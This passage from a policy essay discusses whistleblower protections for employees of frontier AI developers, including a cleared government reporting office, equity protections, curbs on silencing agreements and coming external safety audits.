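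A government whistleblower office could employ technical staff with security clearances, so that a researcher could describe a secret model without breaking the law. The office would most help employees who keep quiet because they expect officials to misunderstand or ignore them. But an office holding secrets from every leading developer would attract spies. It could reduce this risk by asking for a general description first and examining sensitive material at the company. It would also need the power to act, or at least a direct route to a regulator that can.

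Protecting equity would be simpler. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the current federal bills would stop a company from taking back a critic's shares, and that one added sentence would settle the question. They also want Congress to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which would make it illegal for companies to impose a silencing agreement even if they never enforced it. They cite a March 2026 GAO report which found that sweeping secrecy agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. Neither change would let anyone reveal a model's design to a competitor, so security is little reason to delay them.

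The fifth premise is that the most concerned employees leave first, and none of these reforms would directly prevent that. A reporting channel might persuade some of them to stay, but only if they saw managers or regulators act on their reports.

Rules on what employees can safely tell outside evaluators are becoming more urgent. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so many more employees may soon have to work with outsiders.
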